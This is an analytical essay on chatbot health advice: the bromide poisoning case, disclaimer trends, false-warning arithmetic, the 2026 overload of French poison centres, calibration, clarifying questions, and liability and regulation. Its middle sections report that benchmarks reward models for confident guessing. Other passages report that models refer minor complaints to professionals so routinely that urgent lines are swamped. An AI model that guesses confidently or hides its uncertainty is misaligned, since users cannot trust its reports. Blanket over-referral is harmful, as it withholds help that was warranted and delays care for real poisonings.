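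In Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns*, Craig Smollin, a medical director at the California Poison Control System, raises the broader objection that AI can explain what a substance is but can't safely evaluate an exposure, because the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product. That is a strong argument against letting a chatbot decide whether a child who has swallowed something can stay at home. It matters much less for a warning given beforehand, since a chatbot can tell someone not to season food with sodium bromide without knowing the person's weight.

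The warning could say that sodium bromide is not a food, that it builds up over weeks of daily use and can cause confusion and hallucinations, and that anyone already eating it should stop and call a poison control centre. The warning should come right after the word "bromide", since readers easily miss a correction at the end of a long reply. Smollin adds that chatbots often start with good advice and drift into unsafe answers, so a warning in the first reply may need repeating later in the conversation.

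### The decline of disclaimers

General disclaimers have become rarer. In early 2025, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times (*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, 2025). The 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

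The decline was less steady than those averages suggest. The first figure comes from a single model. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash used disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, and without this model the average would have been a little over 1%. Most developers had therefore nearly dropped disclaimers by 2024.

Disclaimers were also scarce in answers about the safety and interactions of medicines, where they might have helped to prevent a poisoning. Across all the models, only 2.5% of these answers included one, the lowest rate of the five subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 0.3% of them, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health.

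Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, so "consult your doctor" didn't count. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, used a wider scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice to seek help. In July 2025 they sent 227 questions from real patients to four models, and 97% of the 908 answers said to consult a professional. The two studies suggest that models had mostly stopped mentioning their own limits but still advised almost everyone to consult a professional.

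A doctor and a psychologist had judged 77 of the questions suitable for self-care or a delayed appointment. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 still answered most of these by telling the person to see a professional, without adding a condition such as "if it gets worse".

*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a larger and more recent study, also found many referrals and few disclaimers. Of 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models, 85% recommended a professional and 11% said the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations. Twenty-one models included that disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers. Disclaimer rates showed no clear pattern across model generations, so the decline may have been less regular than the earlier study implied. The rate would probably be lower than 11% for questions about chemicals, because mental health had one of the highest disclaimer rates in the earlier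 study.

Disclaimer rates vary greatly with the task. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers when the November 2024 version of GPT-4o interpreted mammograms, but *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. In a test on back pain, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions and 28% of answers that involved images. Someone who photographs a mushroom or a bottle may therefore be less likely to get a disclaimer than someone who describes it.

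Restoring the old disclaimers would do little about poisonings, because they are a poor sign of danger. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* checked whether disclaimers were more common in cases where more of the answers were potentially harmful. For DeepSeek R1 there was almost no relationship. Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of danger after someone has seen a warning, shows why this matters:

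P(danger, given a warning) = P(danger) × P(warning, given danger) / P(warning)

If a disclaimer is equally common on dangerous and harmless answers, it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. A specific warning is informative only if it appears more often when there is danger.

### Why most warnings would be false

Even a very good detector would give mostly false warnings, because dangerous questions are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million questions are dangerous, and that a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

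true warnings = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false warnings = 999,900 × 0.05 = 49,995

Only about one warning in 500 would be true. Catching the last dangerous question would barely change that ratio, but cutting the share of harmless questions wrongly flagged from 5% to 0.1% would make one warning in eleven true. For half the warnings to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless question in 10,000.

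A person who asked one question a day would see about 18 false warnings a year and a true one roughly every 28 years. That person would probably stop reading them, but there is little direct evidence of this with chatbots. In *The Transparency Trap*, a small exploratory study, the American school student Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or not at all. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the others, so the question can't have measured the disclaimer's influence well. Some participants took disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more.

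Todkar attributes the weak response partly to people having learned to ignore such notices. The study can't establish that, because it didn't follow anyone over time. The 2021 paper had already called for long-term studies of how people's reactions to warnings change, and they are still needed.

### When a warning is worth its cost

A false warning is not necessarily a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the reader will be poisoned if nobody warns them, *H* the harm of the poisoning and *C* the cost of the warning, including whatever it makes the reader do. Without a warning, the expected loss is *p × H*. With a warning that always works, the loss is just *C*. The chatbot should therefore warn when

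p × H > C

If the warning works only a fraction *e* of the time, the loss from warning is *C + (1 − e) × p × H*, so the rule is to warn when *e × p × H > C*.

Comparing the time lost to a poisoning with the time spent reading warnings gives a rough threshold for when to warn. The man in the 2025 case spent three weeks in hospital, or about 1.8 million seconds, and a one-sentence warning takes perhaps five seconds to read. If the warning always worked, it would be worth giving whenever the chance of such a poisoning was above one in 360,000. If only one reader in ten heeded it, the threshold would be one in 36,000. For a reply that offers bromide as a replacement for chloride, the chance is very likely above both thresholds, even if 99 in 100 people who ask are chemists or pool owners.

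The detector in the example would also pass. Its 50,094 warnings would take about 70 hours in total to read and could prevent up to 99 poisonings.

A warning that tells people to phone a poison control centre takes up much more time. If a call takes ten minutes of the caller's time and ten of a nurse's, the threshold rises to about one in 1,500. If everyone who received one of those 50,094 warnings called, the nurses would spend more than 8,000 hours on the phone. These figures leave out the time other callers would spend waiting.

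### French poison control centres in 2026

Google launched AI Overviews in France on 23 July 2026, and calls to the country's eight poison control centres rose sharply. Noovo Info's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, gives the increases for July and August as 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille. By late November the director of the Marseille centre, Katharina von Fabeck, put the recent increase there at 140%. In Paris the increase exceeded 100%.

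Other reports give different figures. Korvaul (2026), in *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?*, writes that the Toulouse poison centre was taking 250 to 300 calls a day instead of about 100, far more than a 22% rise. Cedar News' *L’IA me dit qu’il y a du cyanure dans un trognon* (2026) puts the increase in November at 60%. The figures may differ partly because they cover different months or peak days, but all the reports describe a large rise that had not ended by November.

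Many of the callers were in no danger. One asked about a yoghurt a day past its date, and another about a salad that had contained a slug. The cyanide in the headline about an apple core comes from the seeds, which can release it when chewed, but one core contains far too few seeds to poison anyone. A warning that leaves out the dose can therefore be accurate and still frighten people needlessly.

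Jérôme Langrand, who directs the Paris centre, told Agence France-Presse that in at least half of calls people said they had consulted Google, ChatGPT or something similar. Some apologised for ringing about something that seemed minor to them, but said the AI had scared them and given them the number.

Such calls hold up urgent ones. The Marseille centre has a single line, which emergency and intensive care doctors also use when a patient in a coma needs an antidote. The centre receives 40 calls an hour between 6.30 and 10 in the evening, and one person is on duty at night. Staff must also record and pass on the details of every call. Two doctors at the Paris centre have already given up.

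Waiting times grow faster than the number of calls. Suppose one nurse takes five minutes per call on average and can therefore handle 12 an hour. With calls arriving at random and varying in length, the simplest formula from queueing theory gives:

average wait = (calls per hour / 12) / (12 − calls per hour)

With four calls an hour, people wait two and a half minutes on average. If calls rise by 140%, to 9.6 an hour, the average wait rises to 20 minutes. These figures are invented, but they show how a needless call that does almost no harm on a quiet line can endanger somebody else on a busy one.

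The evidence that AI caused the surge is its timing and what callers said. The two fit together fairly well in Paris, where a doubling would mean that half of all calls were extra, and about half of callers mentioned AI or a search. But some of those people would have called anyway after checking an ordinary website. It is also unclear why a national launch would raise calls by 22% in one city and 78% in another. AI is still the most likely main cause, because calls rose so suddenly and callers said an AI had told them to ring.

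Korvaul blames developers who make their models extremely cautious to avoid legal liability. That would fit the German study by Reis and colleagues, in which models referred people with minor complaints to doctors, but Korvaul offers no evidence of the companies' motives.

### What the centres propose

On 14 October the association of French poison control centres asked the health ministry for 2 million euros a year to cope with the extra calls. The ministry told Agence France-Presse it was studying solutions. The centres are also considering a recorded message, fuller advice on their websites, and ways to stop AI tools from recommending the centres so routinely. French toxicologists wrote to Google, Mistral AI and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, asking them to improve their chatbots' answers, but had received no reply by late November.

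The recorded message would ask callers without symptoms to ring back during office hours. That would suit the person with the old yoghurt, but it could be dangerous after an overdose of paracetamol, which often causes few symptoms on the first day, when the antidote works best. The message would need exceptions for medicines, and probably for unidentified mushrooms and small children.

Better websites might help, because people could read them before calling and AI search summaries could draw on them. Belgian centres have already changed their site, but von Fabeck says it is too early to know whether that worked.

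Changing the chatbot's answers would deal with the problem closest to its source. A chatbot could tell someone that a washed salad is safe to eat despite the slug, and give the centre's number to someone who has taken too many tablets. But each time it reassured a person instead of referring them to the centre, it would risk missing a real poisoning, as with the Japanese man's mushrooms.

That risk is the main argument for over-warning. A missed poisoning can kill, while a needless call usually takes a few minutes. The centres evidently accept this argument, even though their staff are exhausted. According to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции*, they don't want to discourage people from calling, for fear of missing a dangerous case. Yophy (2026), in *Google et ChatGPT*, likewise tells readers that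 the alert shouldn't stop them from calling if they really suspect a poisoning.

The argument is strong for a sentence in a chatbot's reply, but weaker for a referral to a crowded phone line, where a needless call can delay the treatment of someone who is already poisoned. How much weaker depends on what share of the extra calls concerned real poisonings, which none of the reports gives. If it was one in 100, the AI referrals may have done more good than harm, but if it was one in 10,000, they mostly delayed other callers. The centres already code every call, so they could probably calculate this share.

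## Stated uncertainty and questions asked before answering

A chatbot can warn about a hazard only if it detects the hazard. It could also protect people by asking a question before answering, or by stating that its answer is uncertain.

Admitting doubt helps only if the doubt is accurate, a property called calibration. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated 80% chance of being right. The model is well calibrated at that level if 80 are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 60 are.

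### How researchers measure calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, calculate it by sorting answers into ten bands according to the model's confidence. In each band they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

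expected calibration error = sum over bands of (share of all answers in the band) × (size of the gap)

If a model gets 70% of its answers right when it gives 90% confidence and 60% right when it gives 60% confidence, and each group makes up half its answers, its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

A model can score well on this measure without being very useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The measure also penalizes underconfidence as much as overconfidence, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous in medicine. Tahermazandarani and colleagues therefore also counted how many answers were both wrong and highly confident.

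Researchers can find out how confident a model is by asking it for a number, looking at its wording, or using the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Using probabilities is easy with a multiple-choice question, where researchers compare those of "A", "B", "C" and "D", but harder with free text, because the same answer can be written in many ways. The probabilities may also be unavailable. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, ran five models through a cloud service that always left the probability fields empty, so they had to rely on wording.

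A third method is to repeat the question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such contradictions as a sign that the model has no stable belief. Agreement between answers is weaker evidence of reliability, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

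### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that models keep guessing partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, but no chance if it answers "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favouring guessing.

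OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on a test of short factual questions. The last column below gives their scores if each wrong answer also loses a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Usual score | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

o4-mini does slightly better on the usual score, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. With the penalty, it does far worse, and both models score below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score higher than either.

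If a wrong answer costs *L* points and the model has a chance *p* of being right, then

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L / (1 + L)*. Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence if the penalty is one point, above 75% if it is three, and above 90% if it is nine.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they tested this on four leading models, along with a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed. On ordinary questions, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected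 it. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine, so they still guessed too often even when the question stated the penalty.

Tests are probably not the only reason models give confident answers instead of hedged ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident answers, so preference training can reward them too. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

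Their proposal is limited in practice, as they acknowledge, because people who use a chatbot rarely say how serious a mistake would be for them. Their argument about existing tests is stronger. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Tests that mark answers only as right or wrong also give no credit for asking what the user meant.

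### Medical answers and instructions to be careful

Tahermazandarani and colleagues put 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams to five models. GPT-5 answered 82 to 84% correctly and was slightly underconfident. It was the only model that was reasonably well calibrated, but the others were older or much smaller, so the result may be weak evidence about the chatbots people now use.

The researchers then added cautionary notes to the questions. These ranged in strength from a warning that some clinical details might be incomplete to an instruction to answer cautiously if uncertain. Accuracy hardly changed, which isn't a failure in itself, because the notes removed nothing from the questions and the right answers stayed the same.

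A harder version replaced the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models still chose wrong answers with high confidence. The test is a little unfair because it removed the correct option but no facts about the patient. The question could reasonably be read as having enough information but a bad list of answers.

Cautionary instructions can work in other settings. Omar and colleagues reported in 2025 that a short one made models less likely to accept medical terms the researchers had invented. The chloride question contains nothing false for a model to detect, because chloride and bromide are both real and the chemistry is correct. A general instruction to be careful would therefore probably help less than a specific one, such as to consider whether the user might eat anything the answer names.

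### Whether "I'm not sure" helps the reader

In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, phrases of doubt made readers trust a model's answers less, but such phrases reduce misplaced trust only if models use them when their answers are likely to be wrong.

The models that Sadi and colleagues tested in May 2026 seldom expressed doubt. About 520 of their roughly 1,170 answers were wrong, and three-quarters of those wrong answers expressed none. A reader who rejected every answer with a phrase such as "I think" or "might" would have avoided about 130 wrong answers, but would also have rejected about 70 right ones and still believed the other 390 wrong ones.

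These models had downloadable weights, and the researchers told them to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. A chatbot with different instructions might express more doubt. But if it hedged every answer, its hedges would be no more informative than a standard disclaimer.

### Certain about the wrong question

Even a perfectly calibrated model would not have marked the bromide answer as uncertain, because the chemistry is correct. The answer needs no hedging, and the model assigns it a high probability and would probably give it again if asked the same question.

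Greater factual accuracy would not help either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, one of ChatGPT's new models, made over 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, but the bromide answer contained no factual errors.

The model's uncertainty therefore has to cover the user's purpose as well as the facts. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 1% of people who ask about replacing chloride are planning a diet. Even if the model gives its chemistry a 100% chance of being right, its answer suits only the other 99%. Under the scoring formula, it should answer unless a mistake loses more than 99 points. A test that deducted one, three or nine points for a mistake would reward naming bromide.

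The harm of three weeks in hospital is surely more than 99 times the benefit a chemist gets from a quick answer, so the penalty in this case should be much larger. Kalai and colleagues accept that some mistakes are worse than others. For example, a made-up acronym does less harm than a false capacity limit for a lift. But somebody has to set the penalty, and in an ordinary conversation the chatbot would have to estimate it from what the user might want the answer for.

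Asking a question is better than refusing to answer, because the chemist still gets the answer, only a little later. Let *c* be the cost of that delay, measured against a right answer worth one point. If everyone replies truthfully and then gets a suitable answer, asking is better when

1 − c > 0.99 − 0.01 × L

which means that *c* must be less than *0.01 × (1 + L)*. With a penalty of nine points, a question is worth asking if the delay costs less than a tenth of what the answer is worth. With a penalty of 99, it is worth asking whenever the delay costs less than the whole value of the answer.

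A chatbot should ask a clarifying question before answering when one reading of the user's question is harmless and another is dangerous. If every likely purpose were harmless, *L* would be close to zero and asking would mostly waste time.

### How often models ask

Sadi and colleagues took 142 factual questions and removed a key detail from each. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became a question about "this chief". The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 34% of the time. Otherwise they answered, and their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. Only 27 of the 471 answers first mentioned an assumption or the missing context.

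Most people would notice that "this chief" doesn't refer to anyone in particular. A question about what can replace chloride looks complete, so models would probably ask for clarification even less often.

The bias that Kalai and colleagues describe also appeared in the study's own grading. Its two human raters first graded 238 of the requests and refusals as if they were answers, and marked most of them wrong. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the labels, and reclassified those replies before their analysis.

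Medical exams give models little practice in asking questions. Draelos and colleagues point out that an exam question contains everything needed to answer it, while a patient may type only "How do you treat white patches?" A doctor would ask where the patches were and how old the patient was. In their more serious example, a child has passed out while playing sport, and the chatbot should ask the parent about signs of a heart problem.

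### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, gives chatbots credit for asking questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, typically about 11 for each, and GPT-4.1 grades the replies against them. One of the benchmark's seven themes is context seeking, which *Medmarks* (2026) defines as spotting when key information is missing and asking for the most informative details.

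Early models were unreliable at stating uncertainty and asking questions before answering, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), and their overall scores fell by a third in the worst case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a HealthBench score of 58.3 out of 100 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, compared with 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card has no separate score for context seeking, and the total can't show whether the newer model asks more questions. If HealthBench's seven themes counted equally, a 10-point gain in context seeking would raise the total by 1.4 points, about as much as Astra's whole improvement.

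Long replies tend to score well on HealthBench because they have more chances to meet its criteria, so a reply that only asks a short question is at a disadvantage. OpenAI now corrects for this by adding about three points for every 500 characters a reply is under 2,000. A 200-character question would gain about 11 points, which makes up for some of the criteria it doesn't meet.

Draelos and colleagues criticise HealthBench for penalising unsafe advice only if a physician had listed that advice beforehand. The test would have caught the chloride answer only if one of the physicians had thought of somebody eating bromide. Most of the conversations are also synthetic, so they may leave out the odd plans that real people bring to a chatbot.

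OpenAI considers HealthBench close to the limit of what it can measure in the best models and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, 4.2 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. But as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains, the benchmark's 525 cases are clinicians' queries. Clinicians usually know which details matter and supply them, so a higher score is weak evidence that a model would ask a man about his diet.

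OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Physicians wrote replies to typical health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and other physicians compared these with replies from several models. Older models and the physicians both failed to ask for necessary context more often than GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then available to all ChatGPT users. OpenAI reports no rates. The physicians may have asked fewer questions than they would in a consulting room because they were writing a single reply and could not expect an answer.

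### What a question costs the user

A clarifying question takes more of a user's time than a one-sentence warning, because the user has to reply and then read a second message. Little evidence shows how many questions people will put up with. Users in Zheng and colleagues' study liked being asked, but people might be less patient with a chatbot that questioned them as thoroughly as a doctor does.

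Some people will leave without answering a chatbot's question. The question protects them only if the chatbot waits for a reply before listing substitutes. In 404 Media's test, the question and the list came in the same message.

When a question has only a few likely purposes, a chatbot can avoid the delay of asking which one applies by covering them all. It could reply that bromide replaces chloride in some reactions and pool treatments, that nobody should eat it in place of salt, and that someone trying to cut down on table salt should use less or ask a doctor about potassium chloride. The chemist would spend a few more seconds reading, and the dieter would get the warning without having to explain himself. This works less well when the right advice depends on many personal details, as it often does with medicines.

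### What the chatbot remembers

The missing context may already be in a user's earlier conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found more high-risk advice when their grader could see users' histories. They write that in most of the harms they documented, the history already contained the information needed to avoid the harm. A chatbot that remembered a user's kidney disease could leave out the potassium salt without asking.

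The health profiles covered lasting traits such as chronic illness, lifestyle, state of mind, family situation and money. The model that compiled them had instructions to leave out one-off events and plans. The man in the 2025 case had no medical history, so a profile of his illnesses would have been empty. A remark that he meant to give up chloride would have been much more useful, but the model might have left it out as a passing plan.

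The information a chatbot remembers can also be about the wrong person. Only 46 to 64% of the donated health conversations clearly concerned the user's own health. If a healthy woman asked about a salt substitute for her father, a chatbot that relied on her profile could miss his kidney disease, so it would still need to ask who the question was for.

Models may also make poor use of information about the user. Sadi and colleagues asked 50 harmless medical questions, either without an introduction or as a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Each of the three introductions made the answers about 45% longer. Length doesn't show whether the content suited the person, but a patient and a pharmacology researcher are unlikely to need the same extra length.

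Chatbot memory creates a privacy risk, because a list of someone's illnesses, moods and money troubles could do a lot of damage if it leaked. Researchers can strip names from donated conversations, but a chatbot company has to link each user's memory to an account for the feature to work. Most adults in KFF's poll worried about what happens to medical information that people give to AI tools. Answering a clarifying question reveals less, because the user gives one fact for one purpose and can refuse.

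A company could also store only selected details from a user's conversations. OpenAI's card describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from separate conversations. The company tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence. A similar safeguard against poisoning would not need a full health profile. In the bromide case, a record that the user wanted to stop eating chloride would have been enough, if he had told the chatbot.

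## Reporting, liability and regulation since 2025

On 25 November 2026 the French medicines agency, ANSM, warned the public in a notice titled *Médicaments et traitements* that advice from an AI can be dangerous. *L'ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l'IA pour doser les médicaments* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of eight cases since 2024 in which people suffered adverse effects after following such advice, and that one of them went to hospital.

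Other accounts describe the eight cases differently. Claereboudt (2026), in *Surdosages, erreurs médicamenteuses*, also writes of adverse effects and adds that most came from dosing errors. What's Up Doc's *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments* (2026) calls them medication incidents. Yaktu, which uses AI to help summarise the press, published two different descriptions in two days. *L'ANSM recense huit incidents liés à des conseils médicaux* (2026) reports eight adverse effects, while *L'ANSM recense huit erreurs de surdosage liées à des conseils d'IA* (2026) reports eight overdose errors and lists adverse effects separately.

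The difference between a wrong dose and an adverse effect matters because a wrong dose doesn't always cause harm. Eight people most likely suffered adverse effects, usually after a wrong dose. European rules count harm from an overdose or a medication error as an adverse effect, so one case can count as both a wrong dose and an adverse effect.

*L'ANSM lance une alerte après plusieurs erreurs médicales liées à l'IA* (Jonniaux, 2026) reports that the medicines included paracetamol and migraine drugs, which people took in excess. Yaktu's first summary also lists antibiotics. What's Up Doc mentions translation errors as well as overdoses.

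Three months earlier, the journal *Therapies* had published *When generative AI goes off the rails and leads to adverse drug reactions* (Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues, 2026). Its authors work at pharmacovigilance centres in Toulouse, Lille, Paris, Lyon and Saint-Étienne, which collect reports of harm from medicines. These centres pass their reports to ANSM, so any patients the paper describes may be among the agency's eight, and adding the two sets together could count people twice.

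If the case in the 2025 bromism report had happened in France, ANSM's count would probably not have included it, because the agency monitors medicines and sodium bromide from a chemical supplier isn't one. A poison control centre might have recorded the case, but under bromide rather than the name of a chatbot.

### Why voluntary reports miss most cases

For a case to reach ANSM, the patient has to become ill enough to see a doctor, connect the illness with the medicine and mention the chatbot. The doctor then has to think the case worth reporting and find time to report it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that reporting systems typically missed about 94% of reactions. At that rate, eight reports would represent about 130 cases.

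That figure is only a guess, because the review covered ordinary side effects. Patients may be embarrassed to admit that they followed a chatbot, which would make the true number higher, and Jonniaux thinks it could be much higher. On the other hand, publicity prompts doctors to ask, and some of the eight patients might have taken too much paracetamol anyway. Even an exact count would not give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many people in France have taken medicines on an AI's advice.

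### What a useful report would contain

Investigators need the chat log to find out what the person asked, whether the chatbot warned them and whether they ignored the warning. They also need the model version and the date, because the same question can get a different answer after an update. It would help to know whether the chatbot was searching the web or using its memory of earlier conversations. Investigators also need to know the exact substance, the dose, how long the person took it and, where possible, its level in the person's blood.

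The 2025 bromism report gives the substance, blood level and duration, but not the chat log, model version or dose.

Doctors sometimes confirm a drug reaction by giving the drug again, but this is often too dangerous. Investigators with the log and the same model could safely replay a chatbot conversation hundreds of times and count the dangerous answers. If one reply in 100 were dangerous, 100 replays would have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and 300 would have a 95% chance.

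However, companies retire old models, and logs disappear. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, but bromism can take months to develop. A hospital would do well to ask for the log as soon as a patient mentions a chatbot. The patient should be able to share only the relevant conversation, because the rest of the history may contain private information unrelated to the case.

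The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to one person's health, to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI has signed the Act's code of practice, which gives a company 15 days to report after learning that its model was involved. But nobody, including the hospital treating the patient, has to tell the company, so it may never learn of the incident. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, also requires incident reports, but it is aimed at catastrophes and would not cover a single poisoning.

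### Terms of use and medical device law

OpenAI's terms put medical decisions outside the intended use of its services. Its usage policies, consolidated in October 2025, forbid using the services to provide tailored medical advice without the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional. Its American terms have limited its liability to $100 or what the customer paid over the previous year, whichever is more. These clauses do not make the answers safer. They may help OpenAI in court, though a court may refuse to enforce them in a case of serious injury.

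American law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA kept this distinction when it revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products in January 2026. Congress also excluded some software that helps with clinical decisions, but only when the users are health professionals. A program sold to patients for choosing their diabetes treatment could therefore be a device, while one that suggests meals with less salt probably isn't.

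The FDA can judge a maker's intent from its advertising and product design as well as its terms of use. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment. But the company also invites people to connect their medical records and publishes its models' scores on medical tests, which makes the disclaimer less convincing.

If the FDA classed a chatbot as a device, the company would have to report any death or serious injury that the chatbot may have caused, normally within 30 days. That would be much better than relying on voluntary reports.

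Under the European rules, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on what its manufacturer intends it for. The preamble to the rules excludes general-purpose software, even when people use it in health care, and software for lifestyle and well-being. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

Neither system fits the bromide case well. The man had no disease to treat, so a question about his diet would have counted as a wellness question. If he asked only what could replace chloride, his question did not look like a health question.

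### Whether bad advice is a defective product

Courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for dangerous information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when they picked and ate wild mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. An American appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

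The EU's highest court reached a similar result in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper. A health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the advice and not in the printed paper.

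A chatbot company is in a weaker legal position than either publisher because it designs the program that writes the advice. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to proceed, insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to the bromide answer, because the statement that bromide can replace chloride is an idea, but the failure to add a warning could be a design fault.

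New European rules on product liability apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They count software as a product and stop companies from excluding liability through their terms. They also let a court order a company to disclose evidence, which could include a missing chat log, if the injured person has a plausible case. But under the preamble, information is not a product, so lawyers will probably keep arguing about whether the ruling on a newspaper's horseradish advice also covers advice from chatbots.

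An injured person would still have to show that the chatbot's answer caused the harm. This would have been especially hard for the man in the 2025 case, because he had no log to show his doctors and had chosen to eat the chemical for three months. If an American court found OpenAI partly responsible, it would probably reduce his damages for his own share of the fault, and in some states he might get nothing.

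### The state lawsuits

In 2026 Florida and several other US states sued OpenAI over alleged harms that included dangerous medical advice. An attorney general can often challenge a misleading safety claim without proving that a specific answer injured someone, so a state could win even if chat logs are missing. But a win might change only what OpenAI says about ChatGPT. The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act had a similar weakness, because it regulated labels but not safety.

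### Disclosing the ingredients

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to a list of ingredients is information about how the company made its model and how the model performs. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material. This summary may help copyright holders and researchers, but it could hardly warn a dieter about bromide, just as the hint in Bromo-Seltzer's name did little to protect its buyers.

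Citations beside each answer come closer to a medicine's ingredient label, because a reader can check them. But Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages supported little more than half of the statements in Google's summaries. A chatbot can also give two people different answers to the same question, whereas every bottle of a medicine has the same ingredients. Disclosure would probably be most useful after an injury, if each saved conversation recorded the model version and sources used.

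### Testing before release

Since 1938, American companies have had to show the FDA that a new drug is safe before selling it. The Mount Sinai team that tested ChatGPT Health called for a similar requirement that AI triage systems be validated before the public uses them on a large scale. To test advice about substitutions, a tester could ask a model in many different ways what could replace each of several hundred common foods and household products, then count the replies that name a poison without a warning. If none of 3,000 replies did this, the tester could be about 95% confident that the model failed on fewer than one in 1,000 questions of that kind.

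Testing a chatbot on a set of questions would be cheap, and it would have caught the answer that ChatGPT 3.5 gave when doctors questioned it for the bromism report. But the result would apply only to similar questions, and people also reach dangerous ideas through long conversations. A chatbot company may also change its model every few weeks, whereas a drug keeps its formula after approval, so the tester would have to repeat the questions after each update. This is feasible if a program asks and grades them.

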